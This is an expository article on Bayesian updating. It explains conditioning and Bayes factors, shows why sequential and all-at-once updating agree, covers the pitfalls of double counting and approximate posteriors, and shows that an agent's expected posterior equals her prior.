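# Bayesian updating over a sequence of observations: how each posterior becomes the next prior, and what an agent can foresee about its own future beliefs

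## Priors, posteriors and the rule of conditioning

Bayesian updating is a method of revising degrees of belief in response to evidence. An agent starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses, observes something, and raises or lowers each probability according to how well the hypothesis fits the observation. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose essay on it was published in the 1760s, after his death. Statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities and compare models. Many philosophers treat it as an account of how a rational person should learn.

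Evidence usually arrives in stages, as when a doctor gets one test result and then another. A Bayesian agent handles this by treating her belief after one batch of data as her starting belief for the next. Before each observation, she can list the beliefs she might hold after it and assign each a probability, but the possible changes in her belief, weighted by those probabilities, always average to zero.

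### Credence, conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a train will be late has a credence of 0.8 that it will be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two norms for credences. Probabilism requires an agent's credences at any one time to obey the axioms of probability, so that over a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities they are never negative and sum to 1. The Principle of Conditionalization governs how credences change over time, and it relies on conditional probability.

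The probability of H given E, for any E with a probability above zero, is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality in the year 2000. About 2.4 million people died that year. Some 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died. For an American picked at random, the probability of dying given that the person was 75 or older was therefore 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The probability of being 75 or older given that the person died was 1.36/2.4, or 0.57. People confuse these two numbers easily, and Bayes' theorem is the formula that turns one into the other:

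P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The proof takes one line, since multiplying either side by P(E) gives P(H and E). P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the data. P(E | H), the probability of the data if H is true, is the likelihood of H. The left-hand side is the credence that becomes the posterior, the credence in H after the data, if the agent does learn E and updates in the standard way. The formula is useful because likelihoods are often the easy part. A laboratory can measure how often a test comes out positive among people who have a disease, and a hypothesis about a coin's chance of heads fixes the probability of any run of tosses outright. The denominator follows from the same ingredients, by adding up the ways E could come about:

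P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H).

When an agent compares two hypotheses, H and G, she can skip the denominator altogether. Dividing the theorem for H by the theorem for G cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(G | E) = [P(H) / P(G)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | G)].

The last bracket is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities of the same data under the two hypotheses. The new odds are the old odds times the Bayes factor. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*, gives a medical problem that shows why it is useful to distinguish the Bayes factor from the odds. A physician thinks a breast lump has a 1 in 100 chance of being malignant. The X-ray comes back positive, which happens with about 80% of malignant lumps and 10% of benign ones. The Bayes factor of 8 is fairly strong evidence, but the old odds were 1 to 99, so the new odds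 are 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, with a 0.8 chance of heads if it is biased, and an agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. Before the toss, she can calculate her probability for heads as 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for tails. These probabilities for the next piece of data make up her predictive distribution. Each is an average of the outcome's probabilities under the two hypotheses, weighted by her current credences in them.

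The coin lands heads. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "biased" given heads is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.65, or about 0.615. The odds form gives the same result with less arithmetic, since even prior odds times a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.5 give posterior odds of 8 to 5. Had the coin landed tails, the factor would have been 0.2/0.5, the odds 2 to 5, and the agent's credence in "biased" about 0.286. Her predictive distribution changes with her credences, so after one head she puts the probability of a second at about 0.685.

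### The theorem and the rule

By Bayes' theorem, the agent's credence in "biased" given heads was 0.615 before the toss. The theorem only relates credences that she holds at the same time. The calculation also assumed, without argument, that once she has seen the coin land heads, her unconditional credence in "biased" should be 0.615.

Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, drew attention to this gap in 1967. Suppose a learner has credence p in "A and B" and credence q in B, so that her credence in A given B is p/q. The axioms of probability constrain her credences both before and after she learns B, but no axiom connects the two sets. The coin-tosser could see heads and settle on 0.5 for "biased", or jump to 0.9. Provided she adjusted her other credences to match, she would satisfy Probabilism at every moment.

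The rule of conditioning, which philosophers also call conditionalization, links old credences to new ones. Under this rule, an agent who learns E and nothing more should adopt her old conditional credence P(H | E) as her new credence in H. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology breaks the rule into two steps. The agent sets her credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. For the coin, the factor is 1/0.65.

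| Possibility | Credence before the toss | Credence after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, heads | 0.25 | 0.385 |
| Fair coin, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Biased coin, heads | 0.40 | 0.615 |
| Biased coin, tails | 0.10 | 0 |

The two surviving rows keep their ratio of 5 to 8, which makes the rule intuitively appealing. She learned only that a head came up, and both rows contain a head, so she has no new reason to favor one over the other.

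Jeffrey shows that conditioning on E amounts to meeting two conditions. The new credence in E must be 1 (certainty), and the credences conditional on E must stay the same (rigidity). Certainty alone is not enough. In his example, half of the green jelly beans in a bag are lime and half are mint, so the agent's credence in mint given green is 1/2. She pulls out a bean and sees that it is green and which shade of green it is. She knows that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, so her credence in mint rightly rises to 2/3, whereas conditioning on green alone would give 1/2.

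Her old and new credences both satisfy Bayes' theorem. Conditioning on "green" still gives the wrong answer, because "green" was not all she learned. If a reliable friend had looked at the bean and sent her a telegram with only the word "Green", 1/2 would have been correct. The proviso "and nothing more" is therefore important, and it is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a person who sees something usually takes in more than the sentence she would use to report it.

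Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, starts from much the same observation as Hacking but draws a more radical conclusion. He treats the prior and the posterior as two features of a single probability function, fixed before any data come in. The data only determine which conditional probability to read. He therefore argues that it is a mistake to describe the data as updating the model, and that real learning happens when a model fails its checks and people replace it. He is right that an agent who conditions has committed in advance to every posterior she could reach. But Hacking's learner declines to read off the conditional probability. The instruction to read it off is the rule of conditioning, which still needs a defense.

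### A coin of unknown bias

A second coin example is closer to real statistical problems because one of its hypotheses leaves the chance of heads unknown. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* to study how beliefs change. Under the hypothesis H0, the chance of heads is exactly 1/2. Under H1, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each hypothesis starts with a credence of 1/2.

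H0 has an obvious likelihood: any particular sequence of n tosses has probability (1/2)^n. H1 does not fix a single chance of heads, so the agent has to average. For each possible value of the chance she works out the probability of the data, weights it by how plausible that value is under H1, and sums. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) gives the general recipe, and the result is known to statisticians as the marginal likelihood. With every value equally likely, the sum has a neat form, which *Learning Source Structure* (2026) states for a sequence with n1 heads and n0 tails among n tosses:

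P(sequence | H1) = n1! × n0! / (n + 1)!

An exclamation mark here means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

The first toss does not help distinguish the hypotheses. A head has probability 1/2 under H0 and 1!0!/2! = 1/2 under H1, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the credences do not change. Two heads have probability 1/4 under H0 and 1/3 under H1, which raises the credence in H1 to 4/7, about 0.57. A head followed by a tail has probability 1/4 under H0 and 1/6 under H1, which lowers the credence in H1 to 0.4. Five heads in a row would raise the credence in H1 to about 0.84.

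The second toss can change the agent's credence in H1, although the first could not, because she has since updated her beliefs about the coin's bias under H1. After n tosses with n1 heads, the probability of another head under H1 is (n1 + 1)/(n + 2), so a single head raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas the probability under H0 never changes. To keep updating, she must therefore remember both her credence in H1 and how her belief is currently distributed over the biases H1 allows.

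That spread affects the Bayes factor from the outset. If H1 had a beta(2,2) prior, which favors middling chances over extreme ones, two heads would have probability 3/10 instead of 1/3, and the Bayes factor would drop from 1.33 to 1.2 on the same data. *Workflow Techniques* warns that priors influence Bayes factors even when there are enough data to make their effect on an estimate negligible.

### Fair games and repeated updates

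A martingale is a sequence of quantities whose expected next value, given everything the observer knows so far, equals the present value. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who bets $1 on each toss of a fair coin. If she has $10, she is equally likely to have $11 or $9 after the next toss, so her expected fortune is still $10.

Beliefs can behave like that fortune. Under H1, the agent's estimate of the coin's chance of heads starts at 1/2, and after one toss it will be 2/3 or 1/3, each with probability 1/2 by her own reckoning. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) states formally that a Bayesian agent's running estimate of a coin's chance is a martingale. This holds under the agent's own probabilities, but someone who knew that the coin was heavily biased toward heads could foresee that her estimate would drift upward.

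The statistician Dennis Lindley summed up repeated updating in 1972 with the slogan that today's posterior is tomorrow's prior. "Prior" and "posterior" are thus relative to a particular batch of data. *The Sequential Nature of Science* (2025) applies the idea to research, with the posterior after one study serving as the prior before the next. This raises the question of whether an agent who updates study by study ends up with the same beliefs as if she had read all the studies at once. Nuclear TALENT's *Take-aways and follow-up questions from coin flipping*, teaching material for physicists, poses this question for two tosses of a coin. It also warns against counting the same data more than once. A student who tosses a coin once, gets heads, and repeatedly updates on that result as if it were new will become certain that the coin always lands heads.

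Before the data come in, the agent in the example of the fair and the biased coin knows that her credence in "biased" will go from 0.5 to 0.615 with probability 0.65, or to 0.286 with probability 0.35. Intuition is a poor guide to the average of such possible credences. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, asked what posterior one should expect on average after two planned observations, and most of the Bayesians who answered got it wrong.

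Hacking questioned whether a rational agent must update by conditioning at all. Conditioning gives the same answer in steps as all at once, but that does not settle the question, because other rules can do the same. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) examines rules that replace the likelihood with a loss, a measure of how badly each candidate value fits the data. These rules also give the same answer either way, provided the losses are additive. Dynamic consistency is a different requirement, that an agent still prefer after the data arrive the plan it preferred before. One well-known argument derives conditioning from it. Other defenders of conditioning appeal to bets that a person with a different rule would be sure to lose, or to the reflection principle, on which present credences should match the credences one expects to hold later.

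## Updating in steps and updating all at once

An agent who updates after every study ends up with the same credences as one who waits and updates once on all of them. The proof needs only the definition of conditional probability. Write P for the agent's credences at the start. She learns E1 and conditions on it, so that her credence in any proposition X becomes

P1(X) = P(X and E1) / P(E1).

Then she learns E2 and conditions again, starting from P1. Her credence in H is now

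P1(H and E2) / P1(E2) = [P(H and E1 and E2) / P(E1)] / [P(E1 and E2) / P(E1)].

P(E1) cancels, leaving P(H and E1 and E2) / P(E1 and E2). This is P(H | E1 and E2), the credence she would have reached by conditioning on both at once. The order makes no difference either, because "E1 and E2" is the same proposition as "E2 and E1". The British scientist Harold Jeffreys wrote in 1938 that "it does not matter in what order we introduce our data", in a passage quoted by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers in *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*. The proof assumes that the agent becomes certain of each piece of evidence, and order can matter when she only becomes more confident of it. Rules that give the same final belief whether the evidence is taken in one batch or several are called divisible, and conditioning is not the only one.

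The order of the observations does affect the beliefs along the way. *Sequential Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes, gives the example of an engineer diagnosing a slow server. She assigns credence 0.5 to a memory leak, 0.3 to an overloaded processor and 0.2 to a network fault. She then observes both high processor usage and high memory usage. High processor usage has probability 0.4 given a memory leak, 0.9 given an overloaded processor and 0.2 given a network fault. The corresponding probabilities for high memory usage are 0.85, 0.3 and 0.15.

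| Evidence so far | Memory leak | Overloaded processor | Network fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High processor usage | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| High processor usage, then high memory | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| High memory usage | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| High memory usage, then high processor | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

An engineer who had to act after one test would have repaired a different part depending on which test she happened to run first.

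People's conclusions seem to depend on the order in which they hear things. Someone who hears that Alice is sick and then that Bob visits Alice will probably think well of Bob, and perhaps less well if the sentences come in the reverse order. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025), which gives this example, treats it as a mismatch between human minds and Bayesian updating. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the order of the sentences is also evidence. Speakers usually report events in the order they happened, so a listener who hears about the visit first has some reason to think that the illness came later.

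### When earlier data drop out

Written with Bayes' theorem, the second step is

P(H | E1 and E2) = P(H | E1) × P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | E1).

The old posterior P(H | E1) takes the place of the prior, and the likelihood is now the probability of E2 given both H and E1. The statistical astronomer Tom Loredo gives this derivation in a blog post, *ab posteriori ad priori*, and warns that the dependence on E1 is easy to overlook.

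In many problems E1 does drop out, because anyone who takes H as given learns nothing about E2 from E1. Statisticians then call the two batches independent given H. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is known to be 0.8, earlier tosses give no information about later ones. In the course notes, a bag holds nine fair coins and one such biased coin, and an agent draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly. Each head multiplies the odds on "biased" by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Her credence that the coin is biased starts at 0.1, rises to 0.151 and 0.221 after the first two heads, and reaches 0.924 after ten heads in a row. A single update with a factor of 1.6^10 gives the same result.

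Observations that are independent given each hypothesis can still be dependent when the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. For the agent who was unsure whether her coin was fair or biased, one head raised the probability of a second from 0.65 to 0.685, but only by making the biased coin more probable.

### Five heads in a row

For the coin of unknown bias, the likelihood of the next flip still depends on the earlier flips under H1. The coin is fair under H0, but its chance of heads is unknown under H1, so there each head makes the next one more probable.

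The table below shows the updates for five heads. A beta(a, b) distribution describes belief about the chance of heads and has mean a/(a + b). H1 starts with beta(1,1), which is uniform, and each head adds one to a.

| Toss | Belief about the chance under H1, before the toss | Probability of heads under H1 | Bayes factor for H1 | Credence in H1 after a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
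| 2 | beta(2,1) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/7 |
| 3 | beta(3,1) | 3/4 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | beta(4,1) | 4/5 | 8/5 | 16/21 |
| 5 | beta(5,1) | 5/6 | 5/3 | 16/19 |

Each Bayes factor is the probability of heads under H1 divided by the probability under H0, which is always 1/2. The five factors multiply to 16/3. Updating on all five heads at once gives the same ratio, since their joint probability is 1/6 under H1 and 1/32 under H0. Even prior odds therefore become 16 to 3, a credence in H1 of 16/19, or about 0.84.

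The usual mistake is to carry forward only the credence in H1. The agent then starts every toss with the uniform distribution under H1, so heads always has probability 1/2 under both hypotheses and every Bayes factor is 1. However many heads she sees, her credence in H1 stays at 1/2. She has used P(E2 | H1) where the identity requires P(E2 | H1 and E1). The whole posterior has to become the next prior, including the updated distribution for the chance of heads under H1.

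With larger batches, the same mistake can make the data appear to favor the wrong hypothesis. Wagenmakers takes ten observations, five successes and five failures, which together favor H0 by a factor of 2.71. He splits them into two batches, with all the successes first. The first batch favors H1 by 5.33. If the agent returns to the uniform distribution for the second batch, the five failures also favor H1 by 5.33, and multiplying the two gives a factor of about 28 for H1. If she carries beta(6,1) forward instead, she strongly expects more successes. Five straight failures have probability 0.0022 under that distribution and 0.0313 under H0, so the second batch favors H0 by 14.44. Dividing 14.44 by 5.33 gives 2.71 in favor of H0, the same as for all ten observations together.

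Wagenmakers uses the example to defend Bayes factors against the complaint that they depend too much on the prior. If the factor for the second batch hardly depended on the distribution it started from, it could not have changed so much, and updating in steps would give a different result from updating all at once. He speculates that any other method of comparing models is either equivalent to the Bayes factor or inconsistent in this way. The argument shows that a method insensitive to priors will have trouble with data in batches, but it does not help with choosing the first prior, which is what most critics worry about.

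The same holds for published experiments. Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, reanalyzed a study of whether great apes anticipate that a person will act on a false belief. In the first experiment, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the place where the person wrongly thought an object was, and in the second, 17 of 22 did. With a uniform prior, the first result favors "not chance" over "chance" by a factor of only 1.153. With the resulting beta(21,11) posterior as the new prior, the second result favors "not chance" by a factor of 16.448. The product of the two factors is 18.965, and analyzing all 52 looks together gives 18.961; the difference is due to rounding. If the second analysis had started again from the uniform prior, its factor would have been about 6.9 and the product about 8.

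*On Bayes factor functions* (2025) warns that Bayes factors from separate studies generally cannot be combined by multiplying them. If each study sets its prior without reference to the others, it is unclear what the product measures.

### Repeated and overlapping evidence

Suppose 1 person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects 95% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. In the course notes, one positive result raises the credence in disease from 0.01 to 0.088, and a second, independent positive raises it to about 0.48. A doctor who reads the first lab report twice and updates each time also reaches 0.48, although her evidence supports only 0.088. Applying the chaining identity in full prevents this error. Once she has conditioned on the result, its probability is 1 whether or not the patient is ill, so the Bayes factor for seeing it again is 1.

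Updating twice on the same evidence is harder to spot when data sets overlap than when a single report is reused. Suppose an analyst starts with a beta(1,1) prior for a coin's chance of heads, sees five heads, and saves the posterior, beta(6,1), as next month's prior. Next month the file holds ten tosses, the old five heads and five new tails. If she updates on the whole file, she counts the five heads twice and gets beta(11,6), with an average chance of heads of about 0.65. Updating on only the five new tails gives the correct posterior, beta(6,6), with an average of 0.5.

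Some methods count the data twice by design. One is the posterior Bayes factor, which adjusts a hypothesis to the data and then scores it on the same data. *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past* criticizes the method with a case in which one hypothesis says that every observation will be a success and the other puts a uniform prior on the chance of success. After n successes and no failures, the ordinary Bayes factor favors the first hypothesis by a factor of n + 1. The posterior Bayes factor is only (2n + 1)/(n + 1), which stays below 2 however large n is.

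Ignoring dependence between batches is a milder form of double counting. Another exercise in the course notes has a factory where 5% of products are defective and two sensors check each one. The first sounds an alert for 95% of defective products and 8% of good ones, and the second for 90% of defective products and 5% of good ones. If the sensors err independently, two alerts raise the credence in a defect from 0.05 to 0.385 and then to 0.918. But if the same speck of dust can set off both sensors, a good product that has set off the first might have a 50% chance of setting off the second. The second Bayes factor would then be 0.9/0.5 instead of 0.9/0.05, and the credence would end at about 0.53. If the second sensor only repeated the first one's signal, the credence would stay at 0.385.

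An agent who wrongly assumes independence will get 0.918 whether she takes the alerts one at a time, in the opposite order or together, so agreement between the two methods doesn't reveal the mistake. The same concern applies to the ape experiments, because 29 of the 30 apes tested in the second had also taken part in the first. An individual ape may have its own habits, but the model behind the factor of 18.96 assumes that all the apes share one looking rate.

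Loredo describes a less visible kind of dependence. Two data sets may share a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that is not of interest in itself, such as the sensitivity of the instrument that produced both. If an analyst averages over this parameter separately in each data set and then multiplies the results, she in effect allows the instrument to have two different sensitivities. Multiplying first and averaging afterwards avoids this.

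### How much the agent has to remember

For the bag of coins, the agent needs only her credence that the coin is biased, since each hypothesis fixes the chance of heads. For the coin of unknown bias, two more numbers are enough, because they fully describe a beta distribution. The height of a beta(a, b) curve at a chance t is proportional to

t^(a − 1) × (1 − t)^(b − 1).

If the chance of heads is t, a given sequence of n1 heads and n0 tails has probability t^n1 × (1 − t)^n0. To update, she multiplies this by her beta(a, b) prior, so the exponents add and the posterior is beta(a + n1, b + n0). She can throw away the record of the tosses and keep only the running totals.

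*Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a set of teaching slides, shows such bookkeeping on three years of data. The analyst starts with an optimistic beta(14,1) prior. One success in one trial in 1970 gives beta(15,1), none in five trials in 1971 gives beta(15,6), and one in three in 1972 gives beta(16,8). If she takes the years in reverse, she passes through beta(15,3) and beta(15,8) and still finishes at beta(16,8). She also gets beta(16,8) if she waits and adds all two successes and seven failures at once. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* recommends storing data for Bayesian learning as unordered counts from the outset.

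Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, uses the term "prior sufficiency" for the general principle that the latest posterior should summarize everything relevant in past information, and tests whether people respect it. For an ideal agent, the principle follows from the chaining identity, but only relative to the hypotheses she started with. Suppose she has seen five heads followed by five tails and kept only the totals. If a friend then suggests that somebody swapped the coin halfway through, she no longer has the original sequence, which would have been strong evidence for the swap.

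### Passing on an approximate posterior

Most realistic models have posteriors that a short list of numbers can't describe exactly, so software has to approximate them. The proof of order-independence applies to exact conditioning at every step, and even a small approximation can make the final posterior depend on the order of the observations.

Suppose a program compares the fair coin with the coin biased 0.8 toward heads, starting from even credences, and saves memory by permanently deleting any hypothesis whose credence falls below 5%. It receives six heads and four tails. If the tails come first, the credence in "biased" drops to 2.5% after the fourth, and the program deletes that hypothesis. If the heads come first, that credence climbs to 94%, both hypotheses survive, and the four tails bring it down to the correct value of 30%.

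According to *ab posteriori ad priori*, Ian Evans ran several data sets in turn through BEHR, a program used by astronomers, with each posterior as the next prior. He noticed that the results seemed to depend on the order of the data sets. The program was approximating each posterior before passing it on, which its developers have since corrected.

Minka (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, shows how a more sophisticated approximation goes wrong when each measurement is either a noisy reading of an unknown position or irrelevant clutter. After n measurements the exact posterior is a mixture of 2^n bell curves, one for every way of sorting the measurements into readings and clutter. An older technique, assumed-density filtering, replaces the posterior after each measurement with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance. The chance that a new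 measurement is clutter depends on the current estimate of the position, so a stray point has a different effect early on, when the estimate is vague, than it has later. Detail discarded at an early step may also matter later. Minka's remedy is to go back over the data, typically four or five times, and refine each approximation using the others. His method was markedly more accurate, although on one small data set whose true posterior had three peaks it found only one of them. It also needs all the old data, which chaining was meant to make unnecessary.

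Whether such errors grow or fade over a long series of updates depends on the data. Wang and Gorodetsky (2025), in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches*, split the error after each step into the error inherited from the previous posterior, as changed by the new data, and the new error from the latest approximation. They prove that the inherited error is at most a constant times the previous step's error, where the constant depends on how probable the new data were under the prior. Under mild assumptions, the total error stays bounded as long as the new errors do. They also find that a slightly less accurate approximation may be the better choice if it makes later steps easier to approximate.

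*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) shows that, for a single unknown quantity with a bell-shaped prior, a small error in the prior's mean shifts the posterior's mean by roughly that error times the ratio of posterior to prior variance. If new data cut the variance from 4 to 1, about three quarters of the inherited error disappears. *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) adds that the ratio never exceeds 1 when the logarithm of the likelihood is concave (its graph never curves upward). Minka's clutter problem does not meet that condition.

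The rule also implies that errors are likely to build up when the data carry little information. The ratio then stays close to 1, so old errors persist while each step adds a new one. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) describes this buildup in systems that learn one task after another and keep only their latest approximate posterior. It proposes learning from several past posteriors together, so that an error in any one of them has less effect.

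### What statisticians do in practice

When Stan, a widely used programming language for Bayesian statistics, fits a model, it returns a few thousand random draws from the posterior, not a formula that the next analysis can use as its prior. In a Stan forum thread, *Online inference*, developers say that for a general model the only exact solution is to refit it to all the data, old and new. Refitting is sensible in many settings, but it can be slow when data arrive every day, and it is impossible when the old data are private and their owner will share only the draws.

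Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Using Stan to do sequential Bayesian updating*, lists shortcuts that he and his colleagues have used. They approximate the posterior by a normal distribution or a mixture of several. Sometimes they pass on only the posterior for the model's top-level parameters, or use the model's structure to break the problem into pieces. Another option is particle filtering, which simulates many chains at once. The post also presents Gaurav Sood's proposal to use the normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the posterior draws, which takes two lines of code. Sood expects it to do poorly when the posterior has several peaks, heavy tails or complicated dependence between the parameters.

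Two days earlier, Bob Carpenter (2025), in *chaining bayes priors from posteriors*, had tried a more flexible method from a paper by Chenyang Zhong and colleagues. It places a small bell curve on every posterior draw and uses the average of the curves as the new prior, which preserves odd shapes. On a data set of 1,500 observations, Stan took 2 seconds to fit the first batch and 35 seconds to fit the second with a prior built from 10,000 draws. Carpenter left open how many draws the method needs and how wide the curves should be. The statistician Aki Vehtari replied that 20 parameters is already a lot for this technique, and that it is better to make a prior too wide than too narrow. An overly wide prior loses some of the information in the old data, but an overly narrow one has the effect of adding evidence that nobody collected, and it can take a great deal of new data to overcome.

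A simpler shortcut is to pass on each parameter's posterior separately. *Using posterior as prior (recursively)*, another forum thread, points out that these separate distributions often fail to capture the shape of the joint posterior. Suppose the first batch shows that two effects add up to about 10 but gives no hint of how they divide. If the second batch shows that one of them is 3, an analyst who kept the joint posterior concludes that the other is about 7, while one who kept only the separate posteriors learns nothing about it.

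Some statisticians reweight draws from the old posterior, giving more weight to those that predict the new data well, then resample according to the weights. *Updating model based on new data via PSIS* includes code for this and notes that resampling loses some information.

Ly and colleagues avoid the approximation when the aim is a Bayes factor and the old data are available. By the chaining identity, the factor for a second study given the first equals the factor for both together divided by the factor for the first. They apply this to an experiment in which golfers putted better after being told that their ball was lucky. The Bayes factor in favor of an effect is 1.820 for the original data and 0.318 for the original data combined with a larger replication. The factor for the replication given the original is therefore 0.318/1.820, or about 0.17, which is nearly 6 to 1 against the effect.

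One participant in the *Online inference* thread observes that people who ask how to chain posteriors usually want old data to count for less. A listener's obsession with "Gangnam Style" a few years ago should count for less than the ten sambas she has just played. Exact chaining, with her tastes assumed fixed, would give every song equal weight. If her tastes drift, the model has to include the drift, so the agent must widen its posterior over her tastes a little between batches before using it as the next prior.

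## What an agent can and cannot foresee about its next update

An agent who has settled on conditioning can do the arithmetic of her next update before the data arrive.

### Why the expected change is zero

Suppose she is about to learn exactly one of E1, E2, ..., En. A list like this, whose items exclude one another and leave no possibility out, is an evidence partition. For a single coin toss it consists of heads and tails. If she learns Ei, her new credence in H will be P(H | Ei), and her present probability of learning Ei is P(Ei). Her expected posterior is the average of the possible new credences, weighted by those probabilities:

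P(H | E1) × P(E1) + P(H | E2) × P(E2) + ... + P(H | En) × P(En).

By the definition of conditional probability, each product equals P(H and Ei). Exactly one item on the list is true, so "H and E1", "H and E2" and the rest divide up H without gaps or overlaps, and their probabilities sum to P(H). The expected posterior is the sum of these products, so it equals the prior.

For the coin that is either fair or biased, heads contributes 0.615 × 0.65 = 0.4 to the average posterior and tails contributes 0.286 × 0.35 = 0.1, so the average equals the prior of 0.5.

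The proof works for batches of any size, whether or not the observations are independent. It also works at any point in a sequence, because the agent's credences after ten batches obey the same axioms as her initial credences. It requires that the things she might learn form a partition and that she will condition on whichever one she learns.

Metodiev and colleagues call the result the principle of redundant reflection. An analyst's predictions about future data follow from her models and her prior, so thinking about them can't teach her anything new. They argue that if it did give her a reason to change her beliefs, her models were already faulty or incomplete. They also use the principle to prove a uniqueness theorem about updating rules. Liang (2022) gives much the same intuition in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, that someone who expects more information to change her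 mind should ask why she has not changed it already.

### Two tosses with a beta(2,2) prior

The identity holds for a whole distribution as well as for a single credence. In the first example from Metodiev and colleagues, an analyst has a beta(2,2) prior for a coin's chance of heads and plans to toss it twice. She gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2. After a head, her distribution would become beta(3,2) and she would give a second head a probability of 3/5, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 3/5 = 3/10. By symmetry, two tails have the same probability, which leaves 4/10 for one of each.

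| Heads in two tosses | Probability | Posterior | Estimated chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/10 | beta(4,2) | 2/3 |
| 1 | 4/10 | beta(3,3) | 1/2 |
| 0 | 3/10 | beta(2,4) | 1/3 |

The estimates in the last column average to 1/2, which is where she started. The full curves average out too. At a chance t, the three posterior curves have heights 20t^3(1 − t), 30t^2(1 − t)^2 and 20t(1 − t)^3. Weighting them by 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10 and adding gives

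6t^3(1 − t) + 12t^2(1 − t)^2 + 6t(1 − t)^3 = 6t(1 − t) × [t^2 + 2t(1 − t) + (1 − t)^2].

The bracket is the square of t + (1 − t), so it equals 1, leaving 6t(1 − t), which is the beta(2,2) curve. If she planned 100 tosses, there would be 101 possible posteriors, and their weighted average would still be beta(2,2).

Although the average curve stays the same, every possible posterior is narrower than the prior. The variance of her belief is now 0.05, and it will fall to about 0.032 if both tosses land the same way or 0.036 if they differ, for an average of 0.033. She can't predict which way her estimate will move, but she knows she will be more certain of it.

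### The sixth toss

The second example picks up the coin of unknown bias after five heads in a row. The agent's credence in H1 is now 16/19, or 0.842, and under H1 she holds beta(6,1) for the chance of heads. Her probability for heads on the sixth toss is

1/2 × 3/19 + 6/7 × 16/19 = 213/266, or about 0.801.

| Sixth toss | Probability | Bayes factor for H1 | New credence in H1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
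| Heads | 0.801 | 12/7 | 0.901 | +0.059 |
| Tails | 0.199 | 2/7 | 0.604 | −0.238 |

A small rise is likely and a large fall is unlikely. Multiplying each change by its probability gives about +0.047 in one row and −0.047 in the other, so the expected change is zero. The mathematician Joseph Doob, whom Metodiev and colleagues quote, wrote in 1971 that "the game man plays with nature" as he learns more is fair.

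They conclude that the impact of the next batch of data on the agent's credence is "completely unknown". This is too strong. Before the sixth toss, she knows that her credence will move to either 0.901 or 0.604, and that a rise is four times as probable as a fall. She also knows that the expected size of the move, ignoring its direction, is 0.095. But she cannot expect her credence to be higher or lower on average.

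The first toss of the same coin is an even clearer counterexample, because she knew for certain that it would not change her credence in H1.

The expected change is zero for credences but not for other ways of expressing the same beliefs, such as odds. The odds on H1 are 5.33 now. They will be 9.14 after a head and 1.52 after a tail, and the probability-weighted average is 7.62. The odds on H0 are also expected to rise, from 0.188 to 0.218. Odds rise more steeply as a credence nears 1, so a gain in credence adds more to the odds than an equal loss takes away. An agent will therefore expect the odds on either hypothesis to rise, but this gives her no reason to revise her beliefs now.

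### How much she expects to learn

She can also calculate how much the toss should reduce her uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For two hypotheses with credences p and 1 − p, it is

−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p),

in units called bits. It equals 1 when the credences are even and falls to 0 when the agent is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the expected entropy afterwards.

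Before the sixth toss, the entropy of her credences in H0 and H1 is 0.629 bits. It will be 0.465 after a head and 0.969 after a tail. The probability-weighted average is 0.565, so the expected information gain is 0.064 bits, roughly a tenth of her present uncertainty. She expects to become more certain on average, but there is a one in five chance of a tail, which would leave her much less certain by bringing her credences closer to an even split.

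The expected gain can never be negative, because the agent's possible posteriors average to her present credence. A graph of entropy against credence is an arch that peaks at 0.5, so a straight line joining the points for two possible posteriors runs below the arch. The expected entropy lies on that line, directly below the point on the arch for her present credence. The expected gain is the vertical distance between these two points, and it is zero only if no possible observation would change her credence.

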